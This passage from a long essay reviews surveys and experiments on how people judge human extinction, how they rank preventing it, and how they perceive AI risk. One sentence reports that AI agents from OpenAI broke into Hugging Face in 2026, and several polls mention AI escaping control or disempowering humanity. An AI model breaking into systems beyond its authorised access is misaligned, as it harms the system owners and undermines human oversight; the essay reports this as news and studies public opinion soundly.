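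People also seem to care less about each additional happy person when there are already many. Caviola and colleagues asked participants which of two happy civilizations should exist, where both would last for millions of years but one had ten times as many people. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal population was 1.5 million. The researchers had ruled out overcrowding and shortages and excluded anyone who rejected these assumptions, but several participants still mentioned crowding in their comments.

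This looks like the psychic numbing people show towards deaths, and it could make the loss of trillions of future lives seem hardly worse than the loss of a few billion. However, the two civilizations lasted equally long, and the question was how many people should live at the same time. Someone who prefers a billion people to ten billion may still want that billion to have descendants.

People cared a great deal about how happy a population was. They preferred 1,000 people with the highest possible happiness (+100 on a scale where 0 was neutral) to a billion people at +50. This may help explain why a promise of happiness had such a large effect in the extinction survey.

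People also wanted more happiness than suffering before they would call a world worth having. When happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, participants on average required about 62% of people to be happy. When some people felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured, the figure was about 76%. Someone with this standard who expects the future to resemble the present may not think extinction would forfeit much, particularly if they believe a large share of people are unhappy today.

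People may set an even higher standard for creating a world. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, reports that people wanted an average of about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. The figure should not be applied directly to extinction, because the Center campaigns on this issue and creating a world is different from letting an existing one continue.

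David Reinstein, who summarized two evaluations of *Population ethical intuitions* for The Unjournal, called the paper a strong start that needs follow-up. Its results depend heavily on the question asked. Participants thought that adding one happy person to a world was good. But when they compared 1,000 extremely happy people with the same 1,000 plus 1,000 slightly happy people, they tended to prefer the smaller group.

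*Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* reports that most people appear to care about the welfare of future generations for its own sake, and predicts that this concern weakens for more distant generations. This does not show whether people want future generations to exist. For example, someone can want any great-grandchildren they have to enjoy a stable climate and still think it would be no tragedy to have none.

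### Why someone might give unborn people no weight

A person can think carefully about humanity's future and conclude that losing it doesn't make extinction any worse. The person-affecting view leads to this conclusion. On the simplest version of this view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone who exists in both. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist, so extinction can't be worse for them.

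On this view, extinction in the survey's scenarios is worse than near-extinction only for the 1.6 billion people who would otherwise have survived. E is therefore zero, and if every death counts equally, the first step is four times as bad as the second. This holds even if future people would be very happy.

The philosopher Jan Narveson put the idea in a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Common views about having children show its appeal. Many people think a couple should avoid having a child who would live in agony, but few think a couple who chose not to have children has wronged the happy child they could have had. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry.

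Some philosophers who have clearly considered the future reach similar conclusions in other ways. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) examines four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end civilization and rational life, cause pain or death, and traumatize people. She applies contractualism, which judges conduct by the objections that individual people could reasonably raise, and argues that only the pain or death and the trauma count. Simon Knutsson quotes the philosopher John Leslie's remark that "scores" of professional philosophers see no moral call to keep humanity in existence, and notes that David Benatar thinks a world without humans is not regrettable in itself.

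If adding happy people is neutral but adding unhappy people is bad, almost any realistic future looks worse than none. Suppose that 99 billion future people would be happy and 1 billion would be miserable. The happy lives would not offset the miserable ones, so it would be better if nobody were born, and E would be negative. Pettersson (2013) argues in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* that it is hard to interpret neutrality about creating people without giving governments reasons to favour an empty future. Other philosophers dispute this argument, and someone who accepts it might prefer to give up neutrality rather than favour an empty future.

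Few people in the surveys seem to hold the person-affecting view strictly. Someone who does should think the first step is worse even when the future is wonderful. Only 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans thought so, and some of them will have had other reasons. However, someone who gives no weight to unborn people might still have judged extinction uniquely bad because of the loss of knowledge and culture described in the text.

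### Whether more thought would change people's answers

Schubert and colleagues think the answers to the plain version partly reflect a failure to consider the long term. They suggest that people who thought more carefully might be more inclined to agree that extinction is uniquely bad. In his blog post, Schubert suggests that the answers shift so easily partly because the questions are hard and most people have not thought much about them.

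One piece of evidence is that people who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test are more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. But the effect is small, and the result combines all five versions of the task. People who do well on the test may read more carefully, and so take more notice of a reminder or a description of a wonderful future. They may also differ in education or in how comfortable they are with numbers. The correlation can't show that thinking for longer would change a given person's mind.

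Caviola and colleagues tested that more directly by telling some people to follow their first gut reaction and others to "think long and hard" when choosing between the 1,000 extremely happy people and the larger group that also included less happy people. On a scale from 1 (strongly favouring the smaller group) to 7 (strongly favouring the larger), the average was 3.33 in the intuition group and 3.91 in the reflection group. Reflection moved people towards valuing the total amount of happiness, but only as far as the middle of the scale. The researchers caution that intuition might favour totals when the total is easier to see than the average.

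Other attempts to make people reason more carefully have had less success. Coleman and colleagues found that neither making the stakes of extinction clearer nor training people to multiply stakes by probabilities changed how they ranked preventing extinction against other aims. This is only indirect evidence, because those rankings depend on much more than how bad people think extinction is. The same researchers also gave people a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, and failing in a duty to protect future generations was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. People can evidently recognize the future as a reason once someone mentions it, whether or not they would have thought of it themselves.

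Reflection would therefore probably make more people judge extinction uniquely bad, but there is little reason to expect nearly everyone to agree. About half or more of the participants remained unconvinced after the reminder, even though it covered only one side. In a longer discussion, people would also consider the person-affecting view, doubts about whether humanity would recover, and the suffering that a long future might contain.

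People who have thought a great deal about extinction also disagree about it. Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad in the plain version of the question, and 95% did in the version with a wonderful future. Leslie's "scores" of philosophers, however, saw no duty to preserve humanity. Neither group is typical of the public, so their views don't show how reflection would affect an ordinary person's judgment.

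Some of the remaining disagreement may be about what will happen rather than what matters. *Democratising Risk* argues that the "techno-utopian approach", which treats extinction as the loss of a vast and splendid future, doesn't represent most people's values. The answers to the plain version fit that criticism. But when participants read that such a future would come if humanity survived, about two-thirds of the Americans and three-quarters of the British thought losing it would be worse than losing 80% of everyone alive. About a quarter of each sample seems to have given this answer only because they were promised that future. These people might change their answer to the plain version if they became more optimistic about the future, without changing their ethical views.

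## How people rank preventing extinction against other aims

Judging extinction bad, wanting it prevented, ranking its prevention first and being moved to act are four different attitudes, and survey results differ greatly between them. People who think extinction would be terrible may want little done about it because they believe nobody can prevent it. Others may want governments to prevent it but care more about hospitals. Even people who rank prevention first may do nothing, because one more signature on a petition seems pointless.

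### Bad, and worth preventing

Before testing Parfit's comparison, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% said bad. On scales from 1 to 7, participants averaged 5.61 for how bad it would be, 6.01 for how strongly they felt it needs to be prevented, and 5.69 for whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it. The figure for prevention may be higher only because the scales had different labels. It could also be higher because some people who suspect the world would be better off without humans still want to stop a catastrophe that would kill their family.

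In the American and Chinese surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the share who answered "bad" was somewhat lower, between 66% and 70%. This is probably partly because the surveys also offered the answer "neither good nor bad", which between 21% and 27% of people chose. Some of them might have chosen "bad" if they had been given only two answers.

Coleman and colleagues gave their 2022 American sample a list of reasons, and participants endorsed three most strongly: extinction would destroy all human progress, people have a duty to protect future generations, and extinction would cause pain to those who died. The first two belong to the extinction term E, and the third belongs to the deaths. But participants rated each reason separately, so a high rating for lost progress doesn't show that they would weigh it against billions of lives. Most participants also pictured a catastrophe that killed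 everyone with great suffering. They thought a painless extinction would be less bad, though still bad on average.

In the same sample, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. A later survey asked whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century, and 67% chose an answer above the midpoint. When asked to rate how much different groups could do, on a scale from 1 to 7, people gave governments an average of 5.78, companies 4.87 and ordinary citizens 3.04.

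### Asked alone and asked in comparison

In the 2022 survey, 63% of the American respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Their median estimate of what the world spends on this was 2% of its income, and their median answer for what it should spend was 11%. World income is roughly $100 trillion a year, so 11% would be about $11 trillion a year.

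In March 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 other Americans to rank eight aims by how important each was for society to prioritize, with 1 as the most important.

| Aim | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
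| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

In the survey that made preventing extinction look like the top priority, people did not have to give anything up. They could agree that preventing extinction should come first and also agree that healthcare should. The answers about money have the same weakness. If people wanted 11% of the world's income for each of the eight aims in the table, the total would be 88%, leaving 12% for everything else, including food. Ranking the aims avoids this problem because people can move one aim up only by moving another down.

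But people don't always rank preventing extinction low when they compare it with other aims. Schubert and colleagues asked whether funding work to reduce the risk of extinction was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant much more important. The question grouped the other areas together, and nobody had to say which hospital or school should lose money. It was also part of a survey about extinction, so people may have felt that the researchers expected them to take the subject seriously.

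People disagreed widely about how to rank preventing extinction, which had an average rank of 5.32. If everyone had ranked the aims at random, the standard deviation for each would have been about 2.3. For preventing extinction it was 2.73, which is possible only if many answers were near the ends of the scale. A good number of people probably ranked it first or second while a larger number ranked it last or nearly last, so few may have thought it belonged sixth out of eight.

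People can also give preventing extinction a low rank while thinking extinction extremely bad. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction this century at 5% and believes the best policies would lower it to 4.95%. If they count only deaths, those policies would prevent 4 million expected deaths over the century, or 40,000 a year. They could reasonably believe that better healthcare would save more people than that. Even if they had an E of 1, and so thought extinction twice as bad as the deaths alone, the benefit would only equal saving 80,000 people a year.

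The wording of the list may also have affected the ranking. The other aim phrased as "reducing risks", preventing car crashes, came last, although car crashes kill many thousands of Americans every year. People may prefer broad improvements over protection against any single danger.

### How likely extinction would have to be

People might rank preventing extinction low because they think extinction is very unlikely. To test this, Coleman and colleagues asked participants how likely extinction was, and then how likely it would need to be this century for preventing it to deserve the very highest priority. They call the second answer the required likelihood.

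| | United States, 2022 | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| People whose required likelihood was above their estimate | 71% | 64% |

(The differences between the countries' estimates and required likelihoods were not statistically significant.)

An estimate of 5% is not low, since Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median was 6%. They also cite an earlier study in which only 3% of people expected humanity to die out within 100 years. That result is compatible with a 5% estimate, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century should still name a later date if asked when it will happen.

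The required likelihoods are much harder to understand. For someone who only counts deaths, a 30% chance of losing 8 billion people is 2.4 billion expected deaths, or 24 million a year over a century, compared with about 60 million deaths a year from all causes. If the answers are taken literally, the median American would not give a danger top priority until it was expected to increase deaths worldwide by 40%.

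There are good reasons not to take the answers literally. Among the same Americans, 63% had agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority, yet 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was before preventing it should come first. At least 34% must therefore have given both answers, which contradict each other. Many of them probably had no settled view and worked out an answer to each question as it came.

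### The city of one million

In an experiment on 1,000 Americans in January 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried to get people to make reducing extinction risk the very highest priority at a lower likelihood of extinction. They adapted a method from fundraising, in which a charity first asks what a donor would give to help one person and then asks the same about a group. Half of the participants first read about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and said how likely it would have to be for reducing it to become the very highest priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk that would kill the whole world's population.

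The city question roughly halved the median chance of extinction that people required before putting its prevention first, from 20% to 9.5%. The median should have fallen much further if people were counting deaths. Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city, so someone who would put the city first at a 40% chance should put humanity first at 0.005%. Even someone who demanded certainty for the city should need only a 0.0125% chance for humanity, and the median answer of 9.5% is 760 times as high.

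The same numbers can be read as a judgment of badness. Nobody can require more than a 100% chance for the city, so a person who requires a 9.5% chance for humanity treats the death of everyone as at most 10.5 times as bad as the death of a million people. In the formula D(s), with E at zero, their exponent would be 0.26 or less, which is close to the 0.25 that fits the charity study of psychic numbing. Any positive E would require an even lower exponent.

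But the required likelihood may not measure how bad people think an outcome is. Someone may think that governments shouldn't drop everything else for a danger that probably won't happen, however many people it would kill. Their answer would be a standard of proof, and there is no reason it should fall by a factor of 8,000 when the death toll rises by the same factor.

Participants then compared preventing extinction with healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on scales from −3 (strongly prioritize the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize preventing extinction). The average rating was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people do not set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would have to be to take priority.

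The experiment was a weak test of that idea. With the city question, the share of people whose required likelihood was above their estimate fell from 75% to 63%, so only about one person in eight gained a reason to change their priorities. If each of them had moved a full point towards extinction, the average would have risen by only 0.12, which is about what happened. The city question may also have changed no one's view. People who have just written 20% for a city may put a smaller number for the whole world only to appear consistent.

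### Teaching people to multiply

Two months later, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some of their 568 American participants to estimate how likely an event was and how bad it would be, then multiply the two. One example was a volcano that probably wouldn't erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared. The lesson seems to have worked, since 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the trained participants to use the method in the rest of the survey.

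The training changed neither the required likelihood (a median of 20%, against 22% without training) nor the priority people gave to extinction (an average of −0.69, against −0.68). But it lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was, from a median of 12% to 5%. As a result, the share whose estimate was below the likelihood they required for extinction to come first rose from 61% to 77%.

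People can't work out how bad extinction is by multiplying. Someone who feels that the death of everyone is ten times as bad as the loss of a city will use that ratio in the calculation and get a modest answer. Coleman and colleagues suggest other explanations: people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have priorities that are hard to change.

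The difference between the two experiments was far larger than any effect within them. Without a city question or any training, people leaned towards preventing extinction in January (0.54) and towards the other issues in March (−0.68). Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in two months, but the order of the questions may explain the difference. In January, participants set their priorities before estimating how likely extinction was. In March, they had already written down an estimate and a required likelihood, and most could see that the estimate fell below it. If so, people do use these numbers when they have them in front of them. The January survey also described extinction as the whole human population being killed, which may have made it seem more urgent.

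### Messages meant to make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, and their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

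Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of test only shows how messages compare, so some theme would finish last even if all 18 messages moved people a great deal. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message, about a chatbot that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, and one badly chosen sentence could have lowered the average for extinction. The higher score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that mass death doesn't by itself put people off. They may respond better when they can picture how it would happen.

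A larger British study had a similar result. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, had sought funding for such work in a Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about harms from AI. Human extinction scored 14 on the trial's index of willingness to act, the lowest of all the harms tested, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 38 for harm to relationships. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a petition for AI regulation.

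The petition matters because people are poor judges of what would motivate them. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (*Tell don't ask*, 2026) worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told them what to do worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues relied only on what people found compelling, so their ranking might have been different if they had counted letters to politicians.

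Still, extinction ranked last in both countries, even though the methods and rival themes differed. Appealing to extinction is probably a weak way to recruit most people, at least when it competes with dangers that affect them more directly.

### Why people rejected a warning about AI

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The think tank Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample, 31% of whom disagreed, to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of those who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

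| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |

Most of these reasons are claims about AI that people could believe while thinking extinction infinitely bad, and none is that extinction would be acceptable. For example, one participant couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was a long way off.

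The most common reason, that other problems should come first, is more ambiguous. Many of the comments suggest concern about extinction, though some people who give this reason might care little about it. Some said that climate change would make humanity extinct long before AI could, which is an argument about the best way to prevent extinction. Others objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI, and that the word "alongside" could mean equally important or merely on the same list.

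Doubts about AI as a cause of extinction are common in Britain too. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, unprompted, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and only 9% AI. Most people in the British message trial had probably never thought of AI as a leading threat to humanity, so when a message about AI and extinction fails to move them, we can't separate their reaction to AI from their reaction to extinction.

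### Caring without acting

People's motivation to act on a danger depends on how likely it seems as well as how bad it would be. Someone might think that extinction is a thousand times as bad as mass unemployment, but that AI is a hundred thousand times more likely to cause unemployment. They would then have a hundred times more reason to act on jobs. They would always pick the message about jobs, and their choices would not show that they consider extinction far worse.

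How people rank preventing extinction also depends on whether action seems useful. People in the American surveys thought ordinary citizens could do much less about extinction than governments could, so they may see little point in trying to prevent it themselves. This can happen with nearer dangers too. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

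Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth will make AI more powerful, and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on messages about AI. But people could respond weakly for any of these reasons without thinking that extinction is only slightly bad. If they turn away because they can't bear the thought of everyone dying, their weak response could even be a sign of how terrible they find it.

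The same danger can raise more or less concern depending on how a writer describes it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than statistical ones did, apparently because they were more vivid. Researchers have struggled to replicate the identifiable-victim effect in other experiments, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, messages about extinction are at a disadvantage against competing messages, because it is difficult to tell a vivid story about 8 billion victims.

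People's actions have changed quickly in 2026. In February, the largest protest against AI Britain had seen drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and many of them came out of concern for jobs, art or democracy. Later in the year, 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an appeal to readers to get involved, acknowledged that most people wanted AI developed more carefully but did not yet find the issue extremely important.

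In July AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in September a researcher who had quit the AI company Anthropic warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, had been getting roughly 50 new volunteers a week. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprinted press report, says this rose to about 100 a week after the break-in and 681 in the week of the researcher's warning. These numbers are tiny and come from the campaigners, and PauseAI was also holding protests in three cities that week. Still, the new volunteers had probably started to believe that humanity could end. It is unlikely that hundreds of people suddenly decided that its end would be worse than they had thought.

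## What surveys about AI risk have asked and found

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel compared this with expert forecasts and concluded that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying. The technical report on the survey is dated 26 November 2025, according to the university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

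The 94% looks like an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of a bad outcome that respondents say they would accept. Other pollsters have asked how likely an AI disaster is, how severe it would be, which policies people prefer, or what people would give up to be safer. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

### Where the 4,000-fold gap comes from

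Noetel puts the chance of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. For AI, he cites forecasters with good track records, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. He says that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times according to AI experts.

Noetel seems to be comparing expected deaths per year, though his article does not show the calculation. If AI is 4,000 times as deadly as flying, it causes roughly 600,000 expected deaths a year. This fits his comparison with five Dreamliners crashing every day, if each plane carries about 330 people.

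A 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 1 in 3,750 per year. At that rate, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people, or 28% of humanity, to produce 600,000 expected deaths a year. If the larger multiple goes with the 12% forecast, the same calculation gives 35%. Noetel's figures therefore don't seem to be based on every catastrophe causing extinction. They would be consistent with, for example, one catastrophe in five killing everyone and each of the others killing a tenth of humanity.

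Under the 2% forecast, AI would be about 14,000 times as deadly as flying if a catastrophe killed everyone, and about 1,400 times as deadly if it killed a tenth of humanity. Both figures are based only on the number of deaths, so the exponent a is 1 and the extinction term E is zero.

The gap also depends on which experts Noetel uses. In June the University of Queensland (2026) reported on a later survey of 272 AI experts, which Noetel and others ran with MIT FutureTech, a research group. These experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI at 10% or more over the next five years. That is about 2% a year, or 75 times the yearly rate in the 2% forecast. If both groups meant equally large catastrophes, the gap would grow from 4,000 to 300,000. More likely, the 272 experts, who assessed 24 categories of risk, included much smaller disasters.

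The public's side of the comparison is even less certain, because someone can want AI to meet aviation's safety standards without having any number of deaths in mind. Aviation safety also involves testing aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating crashes, and respondents may have wanted similar oversight for AI. They may have been thinking of self-driving cars or medical software rather than anything that could kill billions of people. Noetel's article does not link the 94% to any particular outcome or death toll.

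The word "expect" can express a demand or a prediction. Noetel treats the answers as a demand, which is probably right, since only 23% of Australians in the survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. But a demand for very high standards doesn't show what limit the 94% would set on the chance of extinction.

### What people would give up to be safer

Noetel also reports that 80% of Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and lengthening lives by 20 years.

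The second trade appears to be the only survey result on what chance of an AI catastrophe people would accept in return for benefits. But Noetel's article describes the outcome as "catastrophic risk", not extinction, and gives no death toll. This matters for the first trade too, because cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% prevents 360 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone, but only 45,000 if it would kill a million people.

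A single probability also can't show where a person's limit lies. Some of those who refused a 1% risk might have accepted 0.1%, while others would have refused any risk. Some may have refused because they didn't believe AI would solve climate change, and others because they think no company should gamble with other people's lives, whatever the odds. Researchers would need to offer the same benefits at several levels of risk to find people's thresholds.

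The support for a 50-year delay is striking because many of the adults surveyed would not live to see the end of it. Supporters might care a great deal about preventing a catastrophe, or they might not expect to miss much. As Noetel describes it, the question mentions the reduction in risk but none of the benefits that people would have to wait for.

In the United States, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked about benefits and risks separately. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the results. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would greatly outperform the best humans at almost every mental task. They then rated possible outcomes as good or bad reasons for or against developing it.

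| Outcome of superhuman AI | Share who called it a good reason |
|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% (to develop it) |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% (to develop it) |
| Possible extinction of humanity | 66% (not to develop it) |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% (not to develop it) |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% (not to develop it) |
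| Transformation of society and its values | 61% (not to develop it) |

At least a third of respondents must have accepted both that scientific progress is a reason to develop superhuman AI and that extinction is a reason not to. They did not have to choose between the two, so their ratings do not show how they would trade one off against the other.

Extinction hardly stands out from the other risks, but this is weak evidence that people think it only as bad as a concentration of power. Respondents judged whether each outcome was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and both can be good reasons even if one is much stronger. The 23% who called extinction a bad reason not to develop it may have thought extinction unlikely, or the double negative may have confused some of them.

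People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI: 79% of the group with the highest knowledge scores did, compared with 48% of the group with the lowest. But the highest-scoring group also gave more weight to every other risk on the list, so its greater concern was not specific to extinction.

Other pollsters have asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. According to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published by the Minderoo Foundation, puts the share at 46%. (Its summary attributes this view to "most" Australians, but 46% is not a majority.) The Lowy Institute offered only two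 answers, one for each side, which may have pushed undecided people to choose. We can learn little from either result about how people view extinction, because someone who fears losing their job and someone who fears the end of humanity could give the same answer.

### How likely people think it is

In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked Australians by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". Of the 1,413 adults it reported surveying, 25% said yes and 75% said no. In a similar poll of 1,481 people that the company ran with the Campaign for AI Safety in August 2023, 20% said yes (Roy Morgan, *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems*, 2023).

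A yes-or-no question like this one does not measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction might answer yes because 2% is a risk, or no because they don't expect it to happen. The rise from 20% to 25% probably reflects growing concern, but people could also have become more willing to describe a small chance as a risk.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026 for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The speaker was the study's co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His talk summarized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky.

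Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A third raised their estimate, while 7% lowered it. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares compare the results with a 2023 survey that did not include that assumption, in which the median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5%.

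The researchers' question and the Harvard question also combine extinction with disempowerment, such as AI taking permanent control of the world but leaving people alive. Someone who answers 50% could therefore think that AI will almost certainly spare everyone's life. The lowest answer option at Harvard was "under 5%", which groups people who see a 4% chance with people who see a one-in-a-million chance.

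In an older poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans which danger was most likely to cause human extinction. An estimated 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from nuclear war at 11% would choose nuclear war, so the small share choosing AI does not have to mean that people think the risk from AI is low.

### How severe people think it would be

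*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing extinction with a lesser catastrophe. The researchers surveyed 396 registered voters in the United States, along with 118 AI experts, in October 2023. The Transformative Futures Institute, a non-profit research organization, paid for the study.

Participants considered 18 possible harms from advanced AI over the next decade or two, in random order. They rated the likelihood of each on a slider from 0% to 100%, then its impact on a slider with five evenly spaced labels: negligible, minor, moderate, major and catastrophic. The harms included the collapse of civilization and human extinction. For extinction, the impact question was "How impactful do you think human extinction might be for society?"

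Voters and experts both rated existential risks, a group that also included rule by an oppressive AI, as less likely than economic or ethical harms but more severe. The difference in severity had a coefficient of 0.96. If that is in log-odds, the usual unit for this kind of model, it corresponds to moving from 50 to about 72 on the impact slider. Voters considered existential risks more likely than experts did.

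The slider has a maximum, as does the seven-point scale in Coleman and colleagues' surveys. "Catastrophic" was the highest label available for both a financial meltdown and extinction, and a person who gave the collapse of civilization 90 points could give extinction at most ten more, however much worse they thought it was.

The collapse of civilization is also not quite the same as near-extinction. The question described global anarchy and suggested that AI might kill too many people for governments to survive. It did not give a death toll or explain whether humanity would recover, so one voter might have imagined 80% of people dying and another mostly looting and hunger.

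No society would remain for extinction to affect, so some voters may have answered the extinction question by rating only the events leading up to it. Both sliders also started at zero, so a participant who skipped one would look the same as a participant who thought extinction negligible.

The sample is also small. Gruetzemacher and colleagues weighted it to resemble all registered voters, which reduced its precision by a factor of 2.8, to about that of a simple random sample of 140 people.

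*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do in the next ten years. Each person saw a random 15, so roughly 230 people rated each one. They used six-point scales for how likely it was, its risk, its benefit, and how positive or negative it was overall. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the ratings of 1,100 members of the public with those of 119 experts. One of the statements they rated is that AI "destroys humanity".

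Across the 71 statements, average ratings of risk and benefit explained 96% of the variation in how positive or negative people found them. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. This suggests that people can judge an outcome separately from its probability, which is useful for surveys about extinction. But a six-point scale leaves even less room than a slider to distinguish between extreme outcomes, and the risk scale asked about risk to the respondent personally, so anyone who expected a civilizational disaster to kill them could give it the same maximum rating as extinction.

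Some ratings of severity also reflect probability. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) reports on two surveys by the Australian National University, in which more than 12,000 people rated the seriousness of 15 possible threats over the next decade. In July 2025, the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses was among the five threats most often rated major or moderate. Someone could call a threat serious because it would do great harm or because it is almost sure to happen.

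### Which policies people choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest experiment on AI policy considered here, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they showed respondents pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also differed in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

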